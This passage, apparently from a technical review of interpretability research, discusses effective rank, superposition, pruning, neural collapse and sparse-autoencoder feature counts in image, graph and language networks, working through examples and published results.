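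| Bonet and colleagues | Six convolutional layers of 16 channels | Neighbours shared between channels, middle layers | Fewer |

The exception is Bonet and colleagues' finding that channels in the middle layers overlapped less when dropout was stronger. Their score could fall even if the channels became easier to predict from one another, as long as each channel ranked the images differently. Another possible reason is that dropout in a convolutional layer often removes single positions from a feature map rather than whole channels. Neighbouring positions in the same channel can then replace the lost value, which reduces the need for a second channel. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations.

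### What happens when channels are removed

Pruning a network, which means removing parts of it to make it smaller, tests whether it needs those parts. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that removing 90% of the channels from ConvNeXt-Base, an image classifier, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 88.23% to 87.50%. Choosing the channels at random gave nearly the same accuracy, 87.51%.

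The result for random pruning is more informative. If a tenth of the channels carried all the information and the rest were unused, keeping a random tenth would preserve only about a tenth of the useful channels, and accuracy should collapse. If each signal has 50 copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. With only two copies, it is 19%. If accuracy survives random pruning, that suggests the information is spread over many channels, although a code like the four-channel example would survive in much the same way as plain copies.

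If channels are redundant, it should also start to matter which ones are kept once few copies remain. In the same study, a method that chose a diverse set of channels beat random selection on all four networks at 98% pruning. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Its method for ranking channels beat the strongest competitor on ResNet-56 by 0.26 percentage points under mild pruning and 0.63 points under heavy pruning.

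Even small accuracy losses can be more serious than they look. In *Efficient Network Inference via Hardware-Aware Architecture Search, Model Pruning & Quantization* (2026), a small network's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.28% at a pruning rate of 70%, then to 93.57% at 90%. Redundancy would produce this plateau and drop, but the error rate had already more than doubled by 70%. ConvNeXt-Base lost 1.5 points of accuracy on corrupted images and 0.7 on clean ones, as one would expect if some of the extra channels had been averaging out noise.

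Other networks tolerate less pruning. *PruneX* (2025) reports that a ResNet-152 lost more than one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 by the time 20% of its channels were pruned, and that its accuracy had fallen from 85.96% to 81.39% at 50%. The result depends on the pruning method as well as the network, and retraining between steps can let the remaining channels learn functions they didn't perform before. Recovery after retraining therefore shows that the network had room to store the information elsewhere, but not that it already held a copy when the channel was removed.

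## When does the layer have more width than the task needs?

A layer can also have a low effective rank because it is wider than it needs to be. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 512 channels in its last layer before the output, whether it has to distinguish ten kinds of object or a thousand. The claim that such a layer has spare width can mean three different things:

- **Low need:** some setting of the weights would solve the task with activations that vary in only a few dimensions.
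- **Low use:** the trained layer's activations vary in only a few dimensions.
- **Trainable when narrower:** a network with a narrower layer, trained from scratch in the usual way, would also solve the task.

Low effective rank shows only that a layer's activations use few of its dimensions. If a narrower network learns the task, that shows the task needs less width than the layer has. However, a task may need less width even if training a narrower network on it fails. Low effective rank doesn't guarantee that the task needs less width or that a narrower network would learn it, and neither of those guarantees low effective rank.

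A network that should report latitude and longitude but has learned only latitude uses one dimension, while the task needs two. A classifier of cats and dogs needs only one dimension in its last layer, but may use many more if that layer still carries information about fur colour, lighting and background.

A layer that uses all its dimensions may still be wider than necessary. Suppose three rare features each have their own channel. The effective rank is close to 3, but two channels would be enough if the features were in superposition, arranged in the 120° triangle from the first section.

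### Neural collapse

The clearest example of a layer using little of its width comes from image classifiers late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this phase, the last-layer activations of all the images in a class converged towards a single vector, the class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from their common centre, with the angles between them equal and as large as possible. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

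The centred means of K classes add up to zero, so they span K − 1 dimensions. The cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1). If each mean has length a, the covariance matrix has K − 1 eigenvalues equal to a²/(K − 1), and the rest are zero. For ten classes, the effective rank is therefore exactly 9, and in a layer with 512 channels the rank ratio is 9/512, or about 0.018. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 2,048 channels, the ratio would be 0.49.

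The collapse happens because these networks minimise cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others. Moving the class means apart widens this gap, while differences between images of the same class don't. Theorists often study this by treating the last-layer activations as free variables and ignoring the layers that produce them. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports that earlier work on this model showed that cross-entropy alone leads to neural collapse when a single weight matrix follows the activations.

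A fully collapsed layer cannot contain many hidden features. If all the training images of cats produce the same vector, no decoder can distinguish a black cat from a white one. It can only recover properties that depend on the class alone, such as "is an animal", and these add no new directions. This conclusion depends on the lack of variation within classes, not on the effective rank.

Full collapse meets the two-part definition of superposition if we treat the ten properties "belongs to class c" as the features and the centred class means as their directions. Every pair of directions overlaps slightly, with a cosine of −1/9, and a linear decoder recovers all ten features exactly from nine dimensions. But each image belongs to exactly one class, so the tenth value always follows from the other nine. The overlap also depends on the choice of origin, since subtracting the mean from ten perpendicular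 vectors of equal length produces the same arrangement.

### How far does the 0.018 apply?

Even a little variation within classes raises effective rank a lot. Suppose the variance within classes is 1% of the variance between them and is spread evenly over all 512 channels. The effective rank is then about 99 and the rank ratio 0.19, although the participation ratio is still only 9.2. That 1% could contain many rare features, so partial collapse is much weaker evidence against extra features than full collapse is.

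Papyan and colleagues also ran their experiments under favourable conditions. They used the same number of training examples in each class, didn't augment the images, and measured the last layer on the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images, so an effective rank measured on new images can be well above 9. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy improved as collapse progressed, but the 2022 paper describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance, including on new tasks.

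Earlier layers may have to represent edges, textures and shapes before the network can combine them into classes, so we can't use the number of classes to work out how many dimensions those layers need.

A linear classifier with biases can separate ten classes in one dimension. If the classes are at positions 1 to 10 on a line and class c gets the score 2cx − c² at position x, the score is linear in x and highest for the class nearest to x. Using nine dimensions lets the classes be much further apart for activations of the same size. A layer with 512 channels can therefore use nine dimensions for a task that needs only one.

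### Why training can use even fewer dimensions

When several layers follow one another, weight decay favours low rank. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, explain this with a chain of L linear maps that must produce a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. The smallest weight-decay penalty that achieves this is proportional to

$$\sum_k \sigma_k^{2/L}.$$

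For a matrix with two singular values of 1, the sum of σ^(2/L) over the nonzero singular values is 2 at any L. For a matrix with a single singular value of √2, the sum is also 2 at L = 1, but it falls to 1.41 at L = 2 and 1.07 at L = 10. In a long chain, each nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount to the penalty regardless of its size, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the rank.

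Súkeník and colleagues used this bias to construct a solution that beats neural collapse. Five dimensions form ten pairs, so each of ten classes can have its own pair, with an activation vector that is nonzero only on those two dimensions. The ten class means fit into five dimensions, or four after centring, compared with nine for neural collapse. Each class has a cosine of ½ with the six classes that share a dimension with it. A ReLU near the output then expands the five dimensions back to ten, which lets the last weight matrix separate the classes.

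In a model of a network's last L layers, a low-rank solution has a lower regularised loss than neural collapse when L = 3 and there are at least ten classes, or when L ≥ 4 and there are at least six. This holds even if every layer is wide enough to give each class its own direction. The solution's rank grows only with the square root of the number of classes, and 4,950 classes would need just 100 dimensions.

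This solution is a much more substantial case of superposition than neural collapse. A non-linear decoder can identify the class exactly, because only one class is present at a time. A linear decoder can explain at most 4/9 of the total variance of the ten class features, because it has only four centred dimensions to reconstruct values that vary equally in nine. The features overlap even though some channels are free, because using more dimensions would increase the weight penalty.

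Gradient descent also found low-rank solutions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two small image datasets. High weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers made these solutions more likely. With low weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, the rank was higher and gradient descent often reached ordinary neural collapse, even where that wasn't the best solution.

### Depth without weight decay

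Garrod and colleagues show that depth alone can favour low rank. Suppose L linear layers turn a layer's activations into class scores, and the activation matrix and every weight matrix have the same overall size, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each has r equal singular values, the overall size of the scores is proportional to r^(−L/2). Concentrating the weights in fewer directions therefore makes the scores larger, which reduces the loss once the network classifies the training images correctly.

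For ten classes and L = 4, an arrangement in two dimensions produces scores about 20 times as large as neural collapse does in nine dimensions. But its class means sit only 36° apart on a circle, so if the scores had the same overall size, the gap between the correct class and its closest rival would be about 12 times smaller than under neural collapse. The larger scores more than make up for this at L = 4. At L = 3 they are only 9.5 times as large, so neural collapse still beats this arrangement. Garrod and colleagues prove, however, that some other arrangement beats neural collapse for L ≥ 3 with at least four classes.

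Training can produce low rank by amplifying differences between singular values. In a simplified setting, a small singular value a of the score matrix initially grows at a rate proportional to a^(2L/(L+1)). For L = 3 the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value twice as large as another grows about 2.8 times as fast, and the ratio between them increases. Random initialisation of a very wide network counteracts this by making the singular values nearly equal at the start.

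Their experiments with trained networks broadly agree. They attached fully connected ReLU layers of various depths and widths to a ResNet-20 and trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network they averaged the scores within each class and computed the effective rank of the result. The effective rank was about 9 at L = 1 and fell as they added layers, with a larger drop on MNIST. It was generally higher with wider layers.

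These results suggest that a layer using nine dimensions might still need more than nine or ten channels during training. A narrower network might have ended up with an even lower rank, and across 45 MNIST models, those with lower effective rank generally performed worse on new images. The extra channels may therefore help training find a good solution that doesn't use most of them. Retraining at the smaller width, as described in a later section, would test this directly.

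This seems to conflict with *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, which found that deep networks have a low effective rank both before and after training, and that low-rank solutions often generalise well on natural data. But neural collapse also has a low rank in a wide layer, and it generalised best in the MNIST experiments. Some randomly initialised networks had a higher effective rank and generalised poorly. Low rank seems to hurt when it falls below K − 1 dimensions and reduces the separation between classes.

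Directions that add nothing to accuracy could still be useful. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) associates higher effective rank in attention and MLP layers with greater robustness to injected noise. This is only an association, but it suggests that we should count any robustness we care about as part of the task before we call a direction unused.

### Overlapping codes in a small logic network

In the pair construction, features overlap because the construction favors using fewer dimensions. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) give a different reason in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs were true or false and formed eight pairs, and the correct output was "true" if both inputs in at least one pair were true. Each pair is a clause of the formula the network must learn. They trained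 the network on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six true inputs.

One neuron per clause would have been enough. The trained network instead spread each clause over several neurons and reused the same neurons for different clauses. Adler and colleagues list the neurons with positive weights for three of the clauses, among the neurons that push the output towards "true":

| Clause | Neurons |
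|---|---|
| Inputs 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| Inputs 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| Inputs 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The neurons are clearly polysemantic. Neuron 4, for example, responds to four clauses. But polysemanticity alone doesn't establish superposition, because the feature directions could still be perpendicular. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point.

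The three clause directions in the table cannot be perpendicular. Two vectors that share nonzero entries are perpendicular only if some products of those entries are negative, so that the sum cancels. ReLU outputs are never negative, and strongly negative biases keep these neurons off until a clause turns them on, so the directions have no negative entries. If each clause activates all its listed neurons equally, the cosines between the directions are 0.41, 0.45 and 0.55, or angles of about 57° to 66°.

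These angles are rough, because Adler and colleagues analyse the signs of the weights rather than the directions of the activations. The neurons that push the output towards "false" could also reduce the overlap in the full layer. And the network only has to output whether any clause is true, so its accuracy doesn't show that a decoder could recover each clause separately. With eight clauses in 16 neurons, the example has fewer features than dimensions. It is good evidence of overlap with spare width, but it doesn't test the recoverability condition.

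Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are so many of them. There are about 5 × 10⁸ ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron out of 16, but about 10²⁶ ways to give each clause any four neurons. Many of the four-neuron assignments wouldn't work, and the number of solutions doesn't determine how likely training is to reach one, so this remains a hypothesis. A shortage of neurons is a less likely explanation, because in related experiments with four-variable clauses, training error began to build up only when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

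### Incidental polysemanticity

Random initialisation can also put two features on the same neuron. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper by Lecomte and colleagues, calls this incidental polysemanticity because it can occur even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

The model is an autoencoder with n features and m neurons, where m is at least n and only one feature is active at a time. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights then shrinks the smaller ones to zero, until each feature has nonzero weight on only one neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start.

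Two features have the same initial favourite with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes one of them away. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, a ReLU at the output can separate them, so both features can stay. With about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

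Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons followed this formula fairly closely. It gives about 64 shared neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest.

In this case the two features' directions overlap, with a cosine of −1. The shared neuron holds the difference between the two features, as in the earlier one-number example, but here both can be recovered exactly because they are never active together. Each such pair is therefore in superposition, even though the layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

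If 64 pairs of features each shared one neuron in a layer of 256 neurons, 64 other neurons would be silent and the layer's effective rank would be about 190. The sharing would cause both superposition and unused capacity, since each pair that shares a neuron leaves another neuron free.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that features never occur together. If the two features of a pair often occurred together, the network would make errors, and training would strongly favor separating them. Many unrelated features of real data rarely occur together, which only approximates the assumption, and the effect could be much weaker in a large network trained for longer.

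### Does spare width count against superposition?

Spare width is evidence against superposition only to the extent that a shortage of width causes superposition. Elhage and colleagues' toy models support that causal link. If we knew that a layer had far more channels than features, we should expect less superposition from this cause.

But low effective rank doesn't tell us that. The earlier example of two triangles showed that features confined to a small subspace may have to overlap, however many channels the layer has. Weight decay can confine them this way in both the pair construction and the text autoencoders described earlier. The next section looks at overlap in graph networks that are wide enough to avoid it.

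If retraining succeeds at a smaller width, the narrower network might work because the task involves few features, or because it packs the original network's features more tightly. We would have to count the features in both networks to tell which.

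## What is found when effective rank and features are both measured?

Researchers have found low effective rank in layers that yield very large dictionaries of candidate features, and strong overlap between features in layers with spare channels. In some small networks, they have counted both features and used dimensions and found more features than used dimensions, which is the evidence needed to infer superposition from low rank. For layers of large language models, every feature count so far depends heavily on the method used to produce it.

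### Attention outputs in language models

Wang and colleagues measured effective rank in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank ratio was about 0.6 for attention outputs and about 0.9 for the other two. The table gives rank ratios for the middle layers of four other models, all measured on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly English text.

| Model | Channels | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
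|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every row, but the residual stream's effective rank is even lower in Qwen3-4B and, on computer code, in Qwen3-8B. This looks odd because the stream contains everything that earlier layers have added to it. Outlier channels could explain these exceptions, though the paper doesn't test this.

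To see how many directions the model needs, Wang and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with their projection onto the n leading principal directions and measured the model's loss. They scored the result as

$$\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{n}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}}-\text{loss}_{\text{original}}},$$

where the "zero" loss comes from setting the activations to zero. For attention outputs, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the loss. MLP outputs needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%.

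The three percentages use different baselines. Zeroing the residual stream removes almost all of the model's information about the text, while zeroing one attention output removes only one contribution, so 1% of the gap is a much smaller loss for attention. This strengthens the contrast, because attention outputs meet a stricter standard with far fewer dimensions. But the loss is averaged over tokens, which can hide rare features, so the other 60.9% of the dimensions may still contain some.

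The size of the heads doesn't force a low rank on the whole attention layer, and neither does the shape of the output projection, the square weight matrix that turns the combined head outputs into the layer's output. Wang and colleagues split the output's variance along each direction into two factors, the variance from the heads and the amount by which the projection stretches or shrinks it. The output's variance follows the variance from the heads in the leading directions, but in the tail it falls mainly because the projection shrinks those directions. Much of the low rank therefore comes from learned weights.

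Wang and colleagues suggest that attention heads overlap in the directions they write to, which they call the superposition of attention heads. If two heads with 128 dimensions each write into the same 128 directions, their combined output spans 128 dimensions instead of 256. This is different from feature superposition, because two heads can share a subspace even if every feature in it is perpendicular to the rest.

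### A million dictionary entries in a low-rank layer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on attention outputs tend to have many dead dictionary entries, which Wang and colleagues define as entries that are never active over 10 million tokens. In an SAE with one million entries, trained on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 87% of the entries were dead.

One likely reason is how training starts. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average only 19% of its squared length in the 768 leading principal directions, so most of it lies in lower-variance directions. The SAE computes each entry's value roughly as the inner product of its direction with the activation vector, and keeps only the 50 largest values. An entry that points mostly into low-variance directions rarely produces a large value. When it misses the top 50, it gets no training signal, so it may never improve.

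Wang and colleagues therefore projected all the initial directions onto those 768 principal directions. They also switched to SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates an entry only when it is active. With a million entries, the projection alone still left many dead, but both changes together left fewer than 1% dead.

The projection works only with the right directions, since training got worse when Wang and colleagues used random subspaces instead. This supports the view that dead entries result from a mismatch with the subspace the activations use, but the paper describes the causal mechanism as unresolved, and rank isn't the only factor in its results. With 32,768 entries and 32 active at a time, 46% of entries were dead at layer 15 of the residual stream and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were nearly equal (3,611 and 3,634). When 128 entries could be active, both shares fell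 to about 0.1%.

The layer has an effective rank of about 2,500 and more than 990,000 live dictionary entries, or nearly 400 entries per effective dimension. This is possible because dictionary directions don't have to be orthogonal, and even a plane can contain a million different directions.

An improved training method raised the number of live entries in the SAE from about 130,000 in the first version to more than 990,000 in the second, for the same layer of the same model. The count therefore can't be a property of the layer, and those 400 entries per dimension don't show that the layer has heavy superposition.

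The extra entries also added little. In a smaller experiment with 32,768 entries, the new starting directions raised the number of live entries from 16,600 to almost all of them, but the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.334 to 0.317. Roughly a third of the signal was still missing, and many of the revived entries may have divided existing features more finely. In a blinded rating of 50 entries from each version, 31 had a clear meaning with the new starting directions and 30 without, but two entries can each have a clear meaning and still represent the same feature.

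Wang and colleagues say that the success of SAEs is not a direct test of the superposition hypothesis. An SAE describes any data as sparse sums of many directions, because it is built on the assumption that activations have that form.

Wang and colleagues compared the live dictionary entries with the low-variance part of the space, which they call the dead subspace, and found that none had a cosine above 0.15 with it. They suggest that the features there may be too weak for the SAE to learn, or that there may be no separate features there. Rare features tend to have low variance, so the SAE is least informative in the part of the space where superposed features could be hardest to see.

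### Counting features per direction in graph networks

Researchers can avoid the dictionary-size problem by choosing a task with a known list of concepts. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò did this in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), using networks that take graphs (nodes joined by edges) as input. Such a network gives each node a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. A pooling step then combines the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph.

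They found feature directions in two ways. For classes of graph, they averaged the pooled vectors of the graphs in each class. For properties of nodes, they trained linear probes and used each probe's weight vector as the direction. They counted only features that the network had learned to some degree: a class had to be recognised in at least half of its held-out graphs, and a probe needed an AUC of at least 0.60. (AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.50.)

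They then scaled the k feature directions to length 1, stacked them as the rows of a matrix, and calculated the effective rank of this matrix. Their superposition index is

$$\text{SI}=\frac{k}{\text{effective rank of the feature directions}}.$$

The effective rank of the feature directions is a different quantity from the effective rank of the activations. The directions all have the same length, so a rare feature counts as much as a common one. In the earlier layer with ten dense and 990 sparse features in 100 channels, the 1,000 unit directions have an effective rank of about 97. Dividing the number of features by this rank gives an index of about 10. Dividing by the effective rank of the activations instead would give 17, and this would rise to 36 if the sparse features became ten times rarer, even if their directions stayed the same.

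The index doesn't show how many dimensions are spare. It can't fall below 1, because a matrix with k rows has a rank of at most k. Four perpendicular features have an index of 1 whether the layer has four channels or 400. An index above 1 also doesn't mean that features outnumber channels, since two features with a cosine of 0.9 have an index of 1.2 in a layer of any width.

Pertl and colleagues added a second measure for the angles between features, the Welch-normalised overlap. It takes the average squared cosine between different features and compares it with two reference values. If r is the effective rank of the feature directions, rounded up, then randomly chosen directions have an average squared cosine of 1/r. The lowest possible average is the Welch bound,

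$$\mu^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\right),\qquad \text{overlap score}=\frac{\overline{\cos^2}-\mu^2}{1/r-\mu^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the least overlap possible in r dimensions, 1 means as much overlap as random directions have, and a score above 1 means more.

However, a score of 0 doesn't mean that the features can be told apart. Suppose four features lie in a plane, 45° apart. The effective rank is 2, the index is 2, and the average squared cosine is 1/3, which equals the Welch bound. Now put two of the features on one axis and two on a perpendicular axis, so that each pair shares a direction. Both measures and the average squared cosine stay the same, but no decoder can determine which feature in a pair is active from the direction of the activation. The average doesn't change because the sum of squared cosines depends only on the eigenvalues of the frame operator, as in the earlier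 derivation of total overlap, and both arrangements have the same eigenvalues.

### What happens as the layer gets wider

Pertl and colleagues first varied the width of the last hidden layer. Each input graph was a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes had one of 16 types. There were 16 classes, one for each type, and a graph belonged to a class if two neighbouring nodes had that type. Under the dataset's rules, each class is present in about 6% of graphs, so the features are fairly sparse.

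The study trained three common kinds of graph network (GCN, GIN and GAT, which differ in how they combine information from neighbours) with 16 random seeds at each width. As the layer widened, overlap first fell, then rose when the width was close to the number of classes, and then fell again.

Their explanation is that the network can use extra width either to spread out the features it already has, which reduces overlap, or to learn more features, which fills the new space. Overlap rose at about the width where the number of learned features reached its maximum. A fall in features per direction can therefore come from better spacing or from fewer features, and you need the feature count to know which.

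In the widest layers, graph-level class directions were close to the ideal, with an index near 1 and an overlap score near 0. The node vectors were much further from it, and their overlap was often at about the random level or above. This may be partly because the layers had too few channels. The node probes covered two concepts for each type ("this node has type t" and "a neighbour has type t"), which makes 32 concepts, and 16 channels can't hold 32 mutually perpendicular directions.

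### Four features that overlap in 16 channels

In a second experiment, Pertl and colleagues removed that shortage by giving each layer 16 channels, four times as many as there were shapes. They built graphs from triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons, linked by short paths. The network had to determine whether each graph contained both a triangle and a hexagon, and whether it contained both a square and a pentagon. They trained each kind of network 250 times and used probes to find a direction for each shape.

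The table shows the percentage of runs in which at least one pair of shapes had directions within about 26° of identical or opposite (an absolute cosine above 0.9).

| Network | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Whole graph, mean pooling | Whole graph, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

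Triangles most often shared a direction with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to how the networks detect shapes. The node vectors depend on short walks through the graph that end where they start, and detectors for cycles of similar length have to use many of the same walks.

The overlap can't come from a lack of channels, so it is evidence against the idea that spare width rules out shared directions. It is weaker evidence of superposition, which also requires that a decoder can recover each feature. An AUC of 0.60 is a lenient threshold, and a single signal that a node is in some cycle could let all four probes pass it. In 15.1% of the GCN runs with mean pooling, all pairs of shapes had an absolute cosine above 0.9, which is what such a signal would produce. Those layers may hold one general feature that all four probes detect.

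Many of these networks were still highly accurate, so they must have kept some information that separates the shapes. That information could lie in the small differences between nearly parallel directions, or in the size of the activations. Training a decoder to recover each shape separately, then testing it on graphs not used to train it, would show whether the four features are present.

### Accurate networks with too few dimensions

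In some runs on the chain task, the pooled vectors used fewer dimensions than there were learned classes. Pertl and colleagues measured the dimensions used by counting the singular values at least one ten-thousandth as large as the largest. This count is much closer to the number of dimensions used than effective rank is.

In these runs, at least some of the features must overlap. The class directions are averages of the pooled vectors, so they lie in the same small space. The argument from low rank to overlap works here because Pertl and colleagues had both a list of classes and a suitable count of dimensions.

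They report that accuracy could remain high. Accuracy alone is not very informative here because each class is rare, and a network that always answered "absent" would be right about 94% of the time for any one class. Meeting the requirement to recognise at least half of the graphs in a class is better evidence that the network had learned the features, though it is still far from accurate recovery.

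Two things kept these networks from using more dimensions. First, the final ReLU turns a channel into a constant zero if its input is negative for every graph. Leaky ReLU, which scales negative values down instead of zeroing them, made such dead channels much less common. Second, the loss is lower when absent classes get strongly negative scores. The network produces these scores by placing class directions more than 90° apart. Moving one class into an empty dimension rotates it back towards 90° from the others, which at first increases the loss. Training can therefore stay in a small subspace until the benefit of a new dimension outweighs that increase.

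The dead channels are unused capacity, and the classes in the remaining dimensions share directions. Low rank in these runs therefore has both causes, and the features overlap partly because too few channels are usable.

### An entropy over dictionary entries

Probes can only count features that someone thought to look for. Bereska and colleagues instead estimate the number of features from an SAE, in five steps:

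1. Record the activations of a layer with N neurons on many inputs.
2. Train an SAE on them whose dictionary has more than N entries.
3. Add up each entry's activation over all the inputs.
4. Divide by the total for the whole dictionary, so that every entry has a share.
5. Take the exponential of the entropy of the shares.

One measure of superposition is F/N, where F is the number of effective features. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that the layer holds more features than it could without interference.

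They tested the method on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. They got reference values by applying an entropy measure directly to the networks' weights, then estimated the same quantity from SAEs, as they would have to in a real network. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. This shows that an SAE can preserve the ranking of networks from less to more superposition, but the numbers may still be wrong, because a correlation ignores differences in scale and the reference was itself an entropy rather than a count of recoverable features.

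The count also depends on how the SAE is trained. In networks with 64 hidden neurons, when the penalty on activations was strong enough, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept growing, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into many entries. They therefore recommend comparing layers measured with the same settings rather than treating F as an absolute number.

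The method gave low ratios of effective features to dimensions (F/N) where we might expect them. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, some compiled directly from a program and others trained from scratch. They found 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions, so its F/N was about 0.3. The ratio rose to 1 as they compressed the network. Further compression reduced the number of features and then destroyed performance, without raising the ratio clearly above 1.

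This demonstrates unused capacity well, since the network could lose most of its dimensions and still do the task perfectly. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't pack features more tightly because they weren't sparse. Reversing a sequence uses mostly the same features on every input, so interference would be constant.

The results are very different in Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 channels. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 entries and ran 20,000 texts through the model. MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. Counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before dropping at the end.

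The peak was in the MLP at layer 1, but the paper gives two values for it. In the text, about 21,000 active entries correspond to 5,600 effective features, or 11 per channel. A figure caption gives 10,000, about 20 per channel. Both values are far above 1 per channel, but the discrepancy makes it hard to draw a more precise conclusion.

The low counts for attention may be related to the low effective rank that Wang and colleagues found in attention outputs, but they could also be partly due to badly trained SAEs. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that low-rank attention outputs tend to leave many SAE entries dead, and dead entries contribute nothing to the entropy. The two measures also rank the residual stream and MLP outputs differently. In the two Pythia models in the table above, the residual stream had a higher effective rank than the MLP output, while in Pythia-70M the MLP outputs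 had a higher count of effective features.

### Does the entropy count recoverable features?

It doesn't, even if the SAE finds exactly the right features. Take again the layer with ten dense and 990 sparse features in 100 channels. Suppose each dense feature has the value 2 on half of the inputs, and each sparse feature has the value 1 on one input in a thousand. Their average activations are 1 and 0.001, so the total is 10.99. A dense feature has a share of about 0.091 and a sparse one about 0.000091. The number of effective features is then

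$$\exp\left(\frac{10\ln 10.99+0.99\ln 10990}{10.99}\right)\approx 20.$$

F/N is only 0.2, although the layer has 1,000 features and 990 of them are in superposition. The entropy undercounts rare features for much the same reason as effective rank does. Bereska and colleagues want rare features to count for less, but this means that an F/N below 1 can't rule out superposition.

The value can also be above 1 without superposition. Suppose a layer has four features, each on its own channel, that follow independent normal distributions with zero mean and equal variance. SAE entries can't have negative activations, so the simplest dictionary that reconstructs the features exactly has eight entries, one each for the positive and negative sides of every feature. All eight have equal shares, so F is 8 and F/N is 2, although the layer has only four features and they don't overlap. A larger dictionary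 could add directions between the axes and raise the value further.

Bereska and colleagues justify using entropy with Shannon's source coding theorem, and interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. But the theorem applies to messages sent one at a time, each with a known probability. Several features can be active at once, and their shares of total activation aren't message probabilities. In the first example above, 1,000 independent features could not all have perpendicular directions with only 20 neurons.

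The entropy also does not measure recovery, since none of the five steps checks whether an entry is active when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, shows that an entry can point in exactly the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present. Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that had compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of the features. In the better SAE, each of the 22 had a matching entry with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, but for two of them the matching entry was not active on any of 500 inputs that contained the feature.

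Both cases came from pairs of features with opposite directions. The SAE used one entry for the line each pair shared. That entry's absolute cosine with both features was almost 1, but it could be active only for the feature on the positive side. Counting matches by absolute cosine would have credited the SAE with one feature too many for each pair.

The audit also gives a much higher failure rate for a deliberately poor SAE: 77%, or 17 of all 22 features, most of which had no close match to begin with. When Bal repeated the analysis with fixed random seeds, the same kind of SAE had 18 close matches, three of which were never active. In GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts passed a looser cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven had an entry that was never active. These samples are small, but checking for activity takes little compute, and a count of recovered features should include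 this check.

### Errors in measuring overlap

Feature dimensionality measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself, but Bal warns that it doesn't show how strongly a network represents the feature. In his two-dimensional example, two perpendicular features have length 1, and a third feature between them has a length of about one millionth. Bal calculates a dimensionality of 1 for the third feature, as if it had a whole dimension to itself.

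This result depends on the audit's formula, which divides a feature's squared length by the sum of its squared inner products with all the features. The standard definition, given earlier as feature capacity, divides the fourth power of the length by the same sum. The two agree when features have length 1, but the standard value for the tiny feature is about 2 × 10⁻¹², which correctly describes a feature that the network has dropped.

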